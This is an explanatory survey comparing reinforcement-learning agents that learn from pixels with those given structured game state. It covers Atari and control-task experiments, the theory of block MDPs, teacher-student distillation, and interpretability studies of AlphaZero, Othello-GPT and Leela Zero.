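Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tested more kinds of input and got less favourable results for the object list. They trained agents with one algorithm, PPO, for 40 million frames per game. Some agents received the usual four grey frames, and others received a masked screen on which everything except the objects was black. A third group received a stack of binary planes, one for each type of object, with 1s marking where those objects were. This idea came from chess programs and is close to AlphaGo's input. The last group received OCAtari's object list.

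| Game | Screen | Masked screen | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 380 | 49 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 906 | 988 | 378 |
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 526 | 199 |

The list was best in Boxing but far behind the screen in five of the other games. Planes matched or beat the screen in every game here except Amidar. Planes and lists are both structured descriptions of the same objects, so the difference probably comes mostly from the layout. Planes keep neighbouring objects next to each other, which suits a convolutional network. The list gives coordinates as separate numbers, so the network has to learn how they relate. The list also covers only two frames instead of four.

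The researchers then changed the games without training the agents any further. Some changes affected only a game's appearance and others its behaviour. Each cell gives the score before and after the change.

| Change | Screen | Masked screen | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: new colours for both players | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| River Raid: new colours | 7,849 → 392 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
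| Amidar: enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
| Pong: opponent stops while the ball flies away from it | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| River Raid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |

Changing the colours in Boxing and River Raid ruined the screen-based agents but hardly affected the agents given planes or lists of objects. This is partly because OCAtari, the software that finds the objects, can read their positions from memory, where colour makes no difference. But the software can also make an agent more fragile. When pigs replaced the old enemies in Amidar, the planes agent lost most of its score, probably because the software assigned the pigs to a different plane.

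Structured input did not generally protect agents from changes in how a game behaved. When all the cars in Freeway were stopped, the player only had to walk across the road, yet every agent did much worse than before. In Pong, the agent that was given a list of objects lost every point once its opponent began to pause.

In a version of River Raid with a straight river, the screen-based agent clearly did best, because the other inputs leave out the river. This didn't matter during training, because the agents could learn the river's course by playing, just as AlphaGo's value network learned the komi. OCAtari's lists also leave out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, because the console's memory doesn't contain it.

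### What this suggests for Go

None of these experiments involved Go or chess, and neither AlphaGo nor MuZero learned a board game from pictures. Any estimate of the gap in Go is therefore an extrapolation from simulated robots and Atari games.

With clean drawings of the board, the gap between learning from pixels and learning from game state would probably be small by the end of a long training run. Stones don't overlap, nothing in the background moves, and the drawing keeps neighbouring points next to each other, as the input planes do. In the control tasks, the gap was usually widest early in training, while the encoder was still learning to read the picture. AlphaGo Zero's training also gives the network much more to learn from than a single reward per game.

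Some differences would make learning from pixels harder in Go than in control tasks. A control agent that misjudges the angle of a knee by a degree can correct itself a moment later, but a Go program that misses one stone may mistake a dead group for a live one. Kostrikov and colleagues' random shifts would also cause trouble for the picture-reading layer that needs the least computation, because its windows have to line up with the points of the board. A shift of four pixels would put half of a stone in one window and half in the next. Rotations and reflections of the whole board would suit Go better, and AlphaGo Zero already used them in training.

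Photographs of a real board would probably widen the gap, because shadows and the players' hands would change the picture without changing the position. Moving backgrounds had the same effect in the control tasks.

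## Why is learning from pixels harder when the picture shows the same state?

A few simple filters can recover the stones from a clean drawing of a Go board, so an agent that gets the drawing has the same information about the stones as an agent that gets a list of them. If the agent that gets the drawing learns more slowly, it must be because it has to discover how to read the picture while it learns to play. AlphaGo didn't have to discover this because its programmers gave it the board directly.

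Two Go positions that differ by one stone show why reading the picture is hard to learn. White surrounds a group of 20 black stones with three empty points in a row inside it. If Black takes the middle point, the group has two separate eyes and is safe. If White takes it, Black can no longer make two eyes, and the group is lost. The difference in score is 46 points, counting the stones and the points inside, which is enough to change the winner of most close games. In a drawing with 8 × 8 pixels per point, the two positions differ in only 64 of 23,104 pixels, or 0.28%.

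If the wood of the board instead becomes a tenth darker, the position stays the same. Yet with 100 stones on the board, the total change in brightness is about 16 times as large as when a black stone becomes white. Changing the stone also alters very little in AlphaGo Zero's planes, only 2 of the 722 bits that hold the current stones, but every difference between two sets of planes is a difference in the game. An agent learning from pictures has to learn which differences matter, because a tiny one can decide the game while a large one can have no effect on it.

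### Rare rewards and moving targets

If someone labelled every picture of the board with the positions of its stones, the encoder would get 361 correct answers per picture, one for each point. Over a game of 150 moves, that makes 54,150 fixed answers. An agent that learns only from the result gets one answer for the whole game. Its encoder learns only from errors in the predicted value or the chosen move, passed back through all the later layers, so its signal about what it misread is weak and indirect.

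Many agents also learn from targets that change during training. DQN, for example, computes its targets from its own network's estimates. If the network lowers its estimate for the best next action from 10 to 4, the target for the same picture falls by almost 6. Early in training these estimates are close to random, so part of the encoder's training goes into learning features that predict noise.

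The images an agent sees also change as it improves. In Breakout, only an agent that already plays well sends the ball behind the wall, so an encoder trained on a beginner's games has no experience of such screens. *RRL* (Shah and Kumar, 2021) describes this as a mismatch between the images used to train the encoder and the images the current policy produces. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) point out in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* that the problem is circular, because an agent needs a good encoder to explore and needs varied experience from exploring to learn a good encoder.

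Lim, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this double burden in agents that learn Atari games from about two hours of play by learning a model of the game and practising inside it. The best earlier agent, DIAMOND, averaged 1.46 over 26 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Lim and colleagues split the games into two halves according to how well four earlier agents had done on them. DIAMOND's average was 21 times as high on the easier half as on the harder half, where it was the worst of all the agents compared.

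DIAMOND's model predicts whole pictures, and its policy network has to learn from 64 × 64 colour images, or 12,288 numbers each. In most of the other agents, the model compresses the screen first and the policy network learns from the compressed version. Lim and colleagues suspect that learning from full images hurts DIAMOND because its policy network must learn both to read the screen and to play from the same few steps of practice. The harder games also offer more actions, and more of them involve shooting, where the same screen can lead to very different results depending on when the agent fires. The researchers' own agent, JEDI, whose policy learns from 1,024 compressed numbers, had the best average on the harder half of the games.

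This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because all these agents play from the screen and they differ in more than the input to the policy network. A gap between the halves was also expected, because the researchers sorted the games by the results of similar agents, but that doesn't explain why DIAMOND came last on the harder half. Full pictures helped in Breakout, where small details matter. DIAMOND scored 4.54 there, against an average of 1.25 for the four earlier agents.

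### Where the encoder meets the rest of the network

A convolutional encoder outputs a stack of small grids, which feed into dense layers, where every unit has a weight for every number it receives. In the 2013 DQN, the encoder's 32 grids contain 2,592 numbers, and each of the 256 units in the first dense layer receives all of them. That layer has 663,552 weights, about 98% of the network's total, while the two convolutional layers have 12,288 between them. If an agent learned to control the simulated walker from its 24 state numbers, a first dense layer of the same size would need only 6,144 weights.

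Sokar and Castro (2025) argue in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this join limits how well larger pixel networks learn. They used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with a deeper encoder than the original. Most of their tests covered 20 Atari games, with 200 million steps per game and five runs from different random starts.

When the researchers made every layer of the agent's network four times as wide, it did worse, although larger networks usually do better in image recognition. Many units in the dense layers had gone dormant, producing almost no output for any input, while few units in the encoder had. The researchers then widened only the join between the encoder and the dense layers, until the network had as many weights as the fully widened one, and the score fell by almost the same amount. When they kept the wide join but made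 the encoder deeper, the score rose sharply. Dense layers are apparently poor at finding useful combinations among thousands of simple features, and do much better when the encoder has already combined them.

The remedy in the paper's title is global average pooling (GAP), which replaces each grid by the average of its numbers:

g = (1 / (H × W)) × Σ F(i, j)

where F is a grid of height H and width W. In the 2013 DQN, this would leave 32 numbers instead of 2,592 and shrink the join from 663,552 weights to 8,192. Sokar and Castro found that pooling improved the scores of widened networks, and it also helped on the full set of 60 games and with the simpler encoder of the original DQN. It beat more complicated remedies, such as gradually removing weights during training. Maps of the screen areas that most influenced the network showed the plain wide network relying on irrelevant background,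 whereas the pooled one relied on the important parts.

Every agent in these experiments learned from pixels, so the experiments don't measure how much of the gap between learning from pixels and learning from state comes from the join. Sokar and Castro also say it is unclear whether the findings apply to other kinds of input.

Averaging over a whole Go board would discard the location of each feature, which a program needs to choose a move. AlphaGo Zero's network instead reduces 256 planes to two before the dense layer that computes move probabilities, so that layer receives 722 numbers rather than 92,416.

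### Dormant units and collapsing features

The same trouble appears in simulated robots that learn from images. *V-Simba* examines the network of DrQ-v2, a successor of DrQ that many later pixel agents copied. It has a shallow encoder, a large dense layer and only one normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers passing through it so that they can't grow without limit. The researchers trained it on the dog-stand task and measured several things during training:

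- **Dormant units.** A unit counted as dormant if its average output was at most a tenth of its layer's average. Many were, so the agent depended on a small part of its network.
- **Feature diversity.** This is the average difference in direction between the lists of numbers that the network computes for different pictures. It was low, a condition known as feature collapse, in which different pictures look nearly alike to the later layers.
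- **Sharpness.** This measures how steeply the training loss curves around the current weights. It was high, so a small change in the weights could change the loss a great deal.

Feature collapse is especially harmful when a small visual difference matters, as in the two Go positions. If the encoder gives both pictures nearly the same numbers, the later layers can't easily predict different winners for them.

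The researchers borrowed their solution from agents that learn from state, whose networks can also become unstable. Their network, V-Simba, has normalisation layers throughout and shortcuts around blocks of layers. It learns a range of possible returns instead of a single number, and its training penalises large weights and rescales rewards to a steady size. To save computation, it shrinks the picture early and passes only 800 numbers to the dense layers. It has 5.0 million weights, compared with DrQ-v2's 7.2 million, and finished a million steps in 4.8 hours, compared with DrQ-v2's 5.4.

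With the same settings across 29 tasks, V-Simba matched or beat agents with more elaborate learning methods. Removing all normalisation layers lowered its average score from 0.549 to 0.492, and so did removing the penalty on weights. Every other change the researchers tried also lowered the average, but most of the drops are no larger than the uncertainty of these averages (0.06 to 0.08), so the evidence supports the design as a whole better than any single part.

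MR.Q's network had fewer dormant units and more diverse features than V-Simba's but scored lower, so the researchers treat such measurements as diagnostic rather than predictive. Of the measurements, sharpness matched the ranking of the networks best. Better network design was not enough on the hardest tasks. On three that use a simulated human body, no pixel agent scored more than about 10 points out of 1,000. The researchers expect that closing the gap to state agents will take better learning methods as well as better networks.

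### How much practice the theory requires

Theorists study the problem in a simplified form called a block Markov decision process, or block MDP. The game has a small number of hidden states, and what happens next depends only on the current hidden state and the action. The agent sees only a picture, drawn at random from the many that the hidden state can produce. No picture can come from two different states, so there is a function, called the decoder, that maps every picture to its state. The agent knows only a set of candidate functions that contains the decoder, such as all the networks of a certain design.

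If the agent knew the decoder, it could turn each picture into its hidden state and learn the game from a table of those states. According to the 2026 survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, the key idea of the field is that learning the decoder multiplies the practice needed, but the agent still has to learn only a small game.

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) proved that the number of possible pictures need not matter. Mhammedi and colleagues later proved a sharper version for their algorithm MusIK. Let S be the number of hidden states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and |Φ| the number of candidate decoders. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, MusIK finds a policy within ε of the best possible one, with high probability, after

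A² H⁴ S¹⁰ (A S³ + ln |Φ|) / ε²

episodes. The Atari screen allows about 10⁷⁰⁸⁰⁰ pictures, and that number appears nowhere in the formula. The candidates count only through their logarithm, so doubling their number adds just 0.7 to ln |Φ|. For all networks with a million weights of 32 bits each, ln |Φ| is about 22 million.

In a toy game with 100 hidden states and 18 actions, A S³ is 18 million. The bracket is then 18 million if the agent knows the decoder and 40 million if it has to find one among those million-weight networks, so the formula's upper limit on practice is 2.2 times as high for learning from pictures. This ratio illustrates how the formula works but doesn't predict how real agents perform, because the limit may be far too high. If the number of hidden states doubles, the limit rises at least a thousandfold. For Go, with about 10¹⁷² arrangements of stones, the limit is too large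 to be useful.

MusIK learns its decoder by predicting which of its own actions led from one picture to a later one. Balls bouncing in the background don't help with this prediction, so the decoder doesn't need to record them. The algorithm explores one step of the episode at a time, finding a set of policies that together reach the possible hidden states at that step and using them to collect experience for the next.

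The theorem requires each picture to belong to only one state. A single frame of Pong breaks this condition, and so does a drawing of a Go board without the history and the player to move. The theorem also requires the set of candidate decoders to contain the right one. According to *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022), algorithms of this kind that have no knowledge of the possible decoders do no better than if they treated every picture as a separate state. Convolutional layers supply some of this knowledge, since they favour decoders that build objects out of neighbouring pixels.

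### How much computation the theory requires

An agent may have enough experience to identify the right decoder and still need an impractical amount of computing time to find it. The practice needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders, but Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) explain in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that the running time of the known general algorithms grows with the number itself. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) gives an example in which the decoder is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about n features. For a tree of size s, an earlier algorithm needed practice in proportion to s × ln n, but time of about nˢ. With 100 features and a tree of size 10, that is about 46 units of practice and 10²⁰ computing steps. The paper's own algorithm runs far faster on such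 trees.

MusIK is fast if it can quickly fit a function to labelled examples, which is an ordinary prediction problem. Deep networks often manage this in practice, although nobody can guarantee it for every set of decoders. If the prediction problem is too hard to compute, so is learning the game. Golowich and colleagues proved that the reverse doesn't hold by constructing games in which exploring takes far more computation than the matching prediction problem, assuming that a certain code-breaking problem is hard. These games hide their state much as a cipher hides a message. No ordinary video game does this, so the result concerns the worst case.

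Rohatgi and Foster (2025) showed in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* that, under mild conditions, an agent can explore if and only if it can predict quantities that depend on the hidden states behind two pictures at once, such as how likely one is to follow the other. If the agent can return to any picture it has already met, predictions from a single picture are enough, which is an easier problem. Software agents can do this in Atari emulators, which can save and restore a game, but a robot with a real joystick can't.

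### Using an encoder that already works

One way to avoid the circular problem is to train the encoder on something else. Shah and Kumar took a network trained to classify photographs of everyday objects, kept its weights fixed, and fed its output to a policy. The policy controlled a simulated robot hand in tasks such as using a hammer. It also received the positions of the hand's joints, and it started by imitating 25 human demonstrations.

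The agent scored almost as well as the same method trained on the exact state, with a similar amount of practice. The encoder still worked as the policy changed because the photographs covered far more variety than the hand's camera images. It also couldn't drift, because it wasn't trained any further. But the demonstrations and joint positions also helped, so the result doesn't show that the encoder alone closed the gap. Established methods of pretraining the encoder didn't help in the imitation tests with moving backgrounds described earlier.

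A pretrained encoder for a Go program would be easy to make, because a computer can draw any number of random positions and already knows the label for every point. But the encoder would only return the list of stones the computer used to draw the picture.

### Using the state only during training

A simulator can give the learning system the state during training even if the finished agent will have only a camera. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, describe a case in which this provably helps. If an agent needs its last L pictures to work out the state, and has no access to the state in training, it can need practice in proportion to Aᴸ in the worst case, where A is the number of possible actions. With 18 actions and four pictures, Aᴸ is about 105,000. When the state is available in training, there is an algorithm whose practice and computing time don't grow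 exponentially with L.

In the vision-based Gran Turismo agents, only the critic received the game state. The critic therefore did not have to learn to read pictures, but the policy still had to learn by trial and error both to read the screen and to play.

A two-stage method separates learning the task from learning to act from pictures. First, a teacher learns the task from the state by ordinary reinforcement learning. Then a student that receives only pictures acts in the simulator. At every step, the simulator gives the teacher the matching state, and the program records what the teacher would have done. Training reduces the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's. This second stage is called DAgger. The student also learns how the teacher would recover from the student's mistakes, because those mistakes determine which situations come up.

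*When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with an agent that learned directly from pictures and whose critic had access to the state. Both were run on 16 tasks, with three random starts each. Eight tasks involved robot arms, five involved moving simulated bodies, and three involved a robot hand. The researchers called a task easy if an agent with the state could learn it within four million steps, and hard otherwise.

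| | Hard tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Final performance | two-stage method clearly better | similar, or two-stage method slightly worse |
| Practice needed, counting both stages | two-stage method seemed to need less, mainly because it ended at a higher score | no clear advantage |
| Total computing time | two-stage method faster on most tasks | two-stage method faster on most tasks |

The two-stage method saved time because its first stage renders no images and trains no encoder. Its results were also steadier. Agents that learned directly from images sometimes lost a skill after learning it, for example on a task where the hand has to turn a pen.

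Both methods used the state in training and produced agents that received only pictures, so missing information can't explain the difference on hard tasks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that learning to read the picture while learning to act is itself a cause of the difficulty. Mu and colleagues suspect that noisy updates during exploration prevent the encoder from learning well. They acknowledge that their line between easy and hard tasks is not rigorous, and the time saved depends on how fast the simulator draws the pictures.

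### When copying a teacher fails

The teacher may rely on things that the student can't work out from its pictures. Song and colleagues tested when this matters, using the walker, dog and humanoid bodies from the control tasks. The teachers learned from the state with MR.Q, and the students copied them with DAgger. When the body moved exactly as commanded, the students did better in less time on all three tasks than agents that learned directly from pictures. Students that only imitated recordings of the teacher kept up on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid.

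The researchers then added random noise to every movement of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise grew, the agents that learned by trial and error overtook the students. Giving the agents more past frames sometimes helped the trial-and-error agents but didn't help the students.

Their mathematical model, a block MDP in which a picture is misleading with a small probability δ, suggests why. If movement is predictable, the student can check each new picture against earlier ones and soon knows the state almost exactly. If the state changes at random, old pictures give little information about the current state, so even many of them can't correct a misleading new one. The student then sometimes applies the teacher's action for the wrong state. An agent that learns by trial and error can instead find actions that work reasonably well given its uncertainty.

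A student that copies a teacher with access to the full state also won't learn to look for hidden information. In StarCraft II, for example, a teacher given the positions of all enemy units would have no reason to send a scout, so its student would never learn to scout, although it would need to. Methods that give the state only to the critic avoid this problem, because the policy still learns from its own results.

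A student sometimes does better with a teacher trained under different conditions from its own. For students that had to cope with a noise level of 0.2, Song and colleagues got better results from teachers trained with more noise than that, substantially better for the humanoid and modestly better for the dog. They attribute this to smoothness, because a teacher that has had to allow for errors in its own movements tends to act similarly in similar states, so confusing two of them does less harm to the student's performance.

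## Does the form of the input make an agent easier to interpret?

An agent that learns from pixels builds its own description of the game inside its network, and anyone who wants to know why it chose an action has to find that description first. An agent that receives a list of named objects starts from a description people can already read, which seems to favour structured input. Many researchers who study neural networks still prefer to give them as little as possible, because a concept nobody supplied, such as the ladder in Go, must have formed during training if it is found in the network, whereas finding a concept that was already in the input proves little.

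A researcher wants to learn what a network can work out by itself, while a user wants a reason for a particular decision, such as "the paddle moved up because the ball was above it".

Some researchers state one of these motives outright. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on the board game Othello with "as few inductive biases as possible", meaning few built-in assumptions, to see how much it could learn from lists of moves alone. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) studies Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. The researchers chose it over the stronger KataGo because KataGo receives ladder information as input, so how it judges ladders is an uninteresting question. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write that their main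 aim was a competitive agent whose reasoning people can follow.

DeepMind's researchers gave reasons other than interpretability for their inputs. Silver and colleagues avoided human data in AlphaGo Zero because expert games are often expensive or unreliable and may limit how strong a program becomes. The Atari researchers used pixels because they wanted one program for many games. AlphaGo Zero's raw board input later proved useful for interpretability, but the idea that anyone chose it for that purpose is only an inference.

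### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given position. The network stays fixed during this training. If the probe also predicts the concept correctly on new positions, the activations contain the concept in a form the probe can use.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose AlphaZero because it plays better than any human and never learned from human games. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and computed the value of each concept in each position. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which scores things like king safety and threats. The researchers wrote 116 more, such as whether the position contains a fork or a pin. For each concept and each layer,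 they fitted

g(z) = w·z + b

where z is the list of 16,384 activations after that layer, w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero. A probe this simple can do little computing of its own, so a good prediction suggests that the network has already done the work. For concepts with a numerical value, the score was r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

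Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps, around the time AlphaZero's choice of moves also changed rapidly. From 64,000 steps on, the probes predicted Stockfish's overall score from the tenth layer with an r² above 0.75. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without tree search.

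McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on AlphaZero's input planes. These probes could already predict how many pieces each side had, so finding piece counts in the tenth layer is not evidence that AlphaZero learned them. The same would hold for liberties in KataGo, whose input marks stones that have one, two or three liberties. Many other chess concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's layers than from its input.

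A network cannot add information about a position, because the position already determines every concept the researchers computed from it. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image with scrambled pixels, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to use. A probe therefore measures how accessible a concept is. Concepts can become more or less accessible as the network computes. For example, threats were easiest to predict from an early layer and much harder to predict from later ones.

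McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays them out, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for them. A probe can therefore score poorly because the network computes something slightly different from the human concept.

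A good score on a probe for a concept shows only a correlation, and the network may never use the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues) tested both whether AlphaZero represents concepts in the board game Hex and whether it uses them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) found that Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

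### A network that never received the board

Li and colleagues gave their network, Othello-GPT, even less information than AlphaZero received. It is a small language model, the kind of network that predicts the next word of a text, but they trained it on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. To the network, these were arbitrary symbols, with no information about which squares are neighbours. Each move in Othello traps opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but not directly who owns each disc.

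After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not have done this by memorising games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves.

A linear probe, like those used on AlphaZero, was wrong at least 20% of the time when predicting whether each square was black, white or empty, only a little better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer lowered the error to 1.7%, while its error on an untrained network stayed above 25%.

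The researchers then changed the internal board to see whether the predicted moves would change with it. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted its activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's error measured against a board on which one square is different, and α is the step size. After enough steps, the probe reported the altered board. The researchers repeated this in the later layers, which otherwise partly restored the original board. If the network uses its internal board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered one.

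The researchers tried 1,000 changes to the network's internal board that led to positions reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to positions no game could produce. Compared with the legal moves on the altered boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors respectively before the change, and 0.12 and 0.06 after it. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the network's output depends on the internal board.

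*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe with an extra layer might compute the board itself instead of finding it in the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely resolves this doubt by showing that a linear probe works if it predicts "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". Changing the activations along the directions this probe finds has the same effect on the moves. AlphaGo Zero's programmers built this coding into its input planes, whereas Othello-GPT developed it in training.

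Even a linear probe's accuracy can be misleadingly high if much of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a floor, the accuracy possible without working out which discs have changed colour. The useful measure is how much of the gap between this floor and 100% the probe closes. If the floor is 80% and the probe reaches 95%, for example, it closes three quarters of the gap. For Othello-GPT, the linear probe reached 99% accuracy with the "mine" and "yours" coding and closed 92% of the gap, so the network does keep track of the changes of colour.

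*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates its internal board and then uses that board to predict legal moves. The result doesn't depend on one design, since Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

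The evidence is weaker for games played to win. A second version of Othello-GPT, trained on about 112,000 championship games, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified about 9.4% of the squares. This version had far less training data than the first, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the harder task.

### Ladders and liberties inside Go networks

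Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, using only its behaviour in games it played at different stages of training. This surprised them because ladders are among the first things human players learn. The finding is evidence about learning only because AlphaGo Zero's input had no ladder planes. The first AlphaGo received two, so a ladder it played well might just reflect its input.

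The researchers who studied Leela Zero looked inside the network. They built 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a defending stone stood in the ladder's path, where it would let the defender escape. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without that stone and 3% with it.

They then ran the network on the position without the stone, but replaced some of its activations with those from the other position, a method called activation patching. If the replaced activations encode the network's evaluation of the ladder, the probability should fall towards 3%. The network has 40 blocks, each with 256 grids of activations. Replacing the same grid in each of the first five blocks, 1,805 numbers in total, produced 79.9% of the full effect. The next most important grid produced 15.7%. Information can travel only two points across the board per block,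 so the network evaluates the ladder about as early as it can.

The study covers only simple ladders running in one direction, and Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for other ladders. The researchers also couldn't fully explain how Leela Zero computes the numbers in the important grid.

They also expected a strong Go network to have a concept of liberties that applies to groups of any size and shape. An expert player argued in a reply to the study that the network probably counts what the player called "fighting liberties" instead, meaning the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent would lose a stone by filling the other without a preparatory move. The capture then takes three moves, so a probe for literal liberties would test for a 2 where the network might represent a 3.

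Other players had already found positions in which Leela Zero doesn't notice that a large group is about to be captured. According to the reply, this suggests that the network relies on many rules of thumb that usually work rather than a general method of counting. The reply recommended studying eyes instead, because a program only has to count to two.

KataGo receives ladders and liberty counts as input, but it still misjudges some positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that learned to beat top Go programs by exploiting their misjudgement of groups that form a ring. Wu suspects that information travels around the ring and the network can't tell when that information has returned to its starting point.

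People also have to decide which concepts to look for. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) takes them from comments on 10,000 Go games and describes probes for terms such as "ko" (the repetition rule) and "atari" in two Go networks. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) instead starts with the combinations of stones that most affect a network's estimate of who is winning. Professional players recognised some of these shapes but were confused by others. In one game, the network treated a combination of three stones as good for White and another combination, which shared two of those stones, as good for Black, and the players could not explain why.

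Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that such mismatches are typical. According to Freeborn, deep networks often understand a subject in the sense that they have an internal model that supports reliable predictions, but the model's parts rarely match the subject's natural variables and work only in limited areas. A network may therefore have a working substitute for a human concept even when researchers find no sign of the concept itself.

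### Maps that lie over the screen

An agent that learns from the screen is easier to interpret in one way, because its input is a picture and an explanation can be a picture too. A saliency map marks the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and measure how much the output changes, then repeat for every patch. If blurring the ball lowers the probability of moving up from 0.9 to 0.3 and blurring the score changes nothing, the map is bright at the ball and dark at the score.

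*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a test of whether saliency maps can expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. The researchers added a few "hint pixels" to the screen that showed which move a trained expert would make. One group of agents learned to copy the expert from these screens. A control group learned from screens on which the hint pixels had random values, so it had to use the game itself. Both groups scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because the first group relied on the hint pixels.

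The researchers also showed videos of two agents to about 30 engineering students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 48% chose the agent that copied the hints and 36% chose the other. With the maps, the figures were 26% and 58%.

In that test, the researchers knew what the agent relied on before they made the map. Guessing an agent's strategy from a map, which is the more common use, is much less reliable. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed explanations that researchers had based on such maps and found that they were often subjective and impossible to refute. They proposed changing the game and checking whether the agent reacts as the explanation predicts. Pong shows why such tests are needed. Maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible, but Delfosse and colleagues found that the agents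 largely ignored the ball and followed the opponent's paddle.

Attribution maps divide the credit for one output, such as the estimated chance of success, among the features in one of the network's layers, and show which features raised or lowered it. Researchers applied them to CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the agent dodges hazards to reach a coin. The agent received a 64 × 64 colour picture, in which two small squares showed its horizontal and vertical speed.

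The researchers sorted the activations of one middle layer into eight features, most of which responded to recognisable objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The maps explained some of the network's mistakes. At one point its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while its losses to other hazards hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20% of levels this way, so the edited agent evidently had another way of detecting them.

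Their "diversity hypothesis" is that a network forms interpretable features if and only if its training is varied enough. They tested it by training agents on different numbers of levels. Two people then judged what share of the features made sense.

| Levels in training | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
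| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent that trains on a few levels can memorise them, and its features then often respond to irrelevant background details. An agent trained on varied levels has to recognise the objects. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. The interpretability ratings were subjective, and raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. If the hypothesis is right, varied training matters at least as much for interpretability as whether the input is pixels.

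Even with randomised levels, when the researchers generated images to show what single features respond to, they got only shapeless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. They suspect that CoinRun requires so little vision that the network gets by with small configurations of pixels. Patches cut from real screens worked better, and showed that some features respond to things like coins or the ends of platforms.

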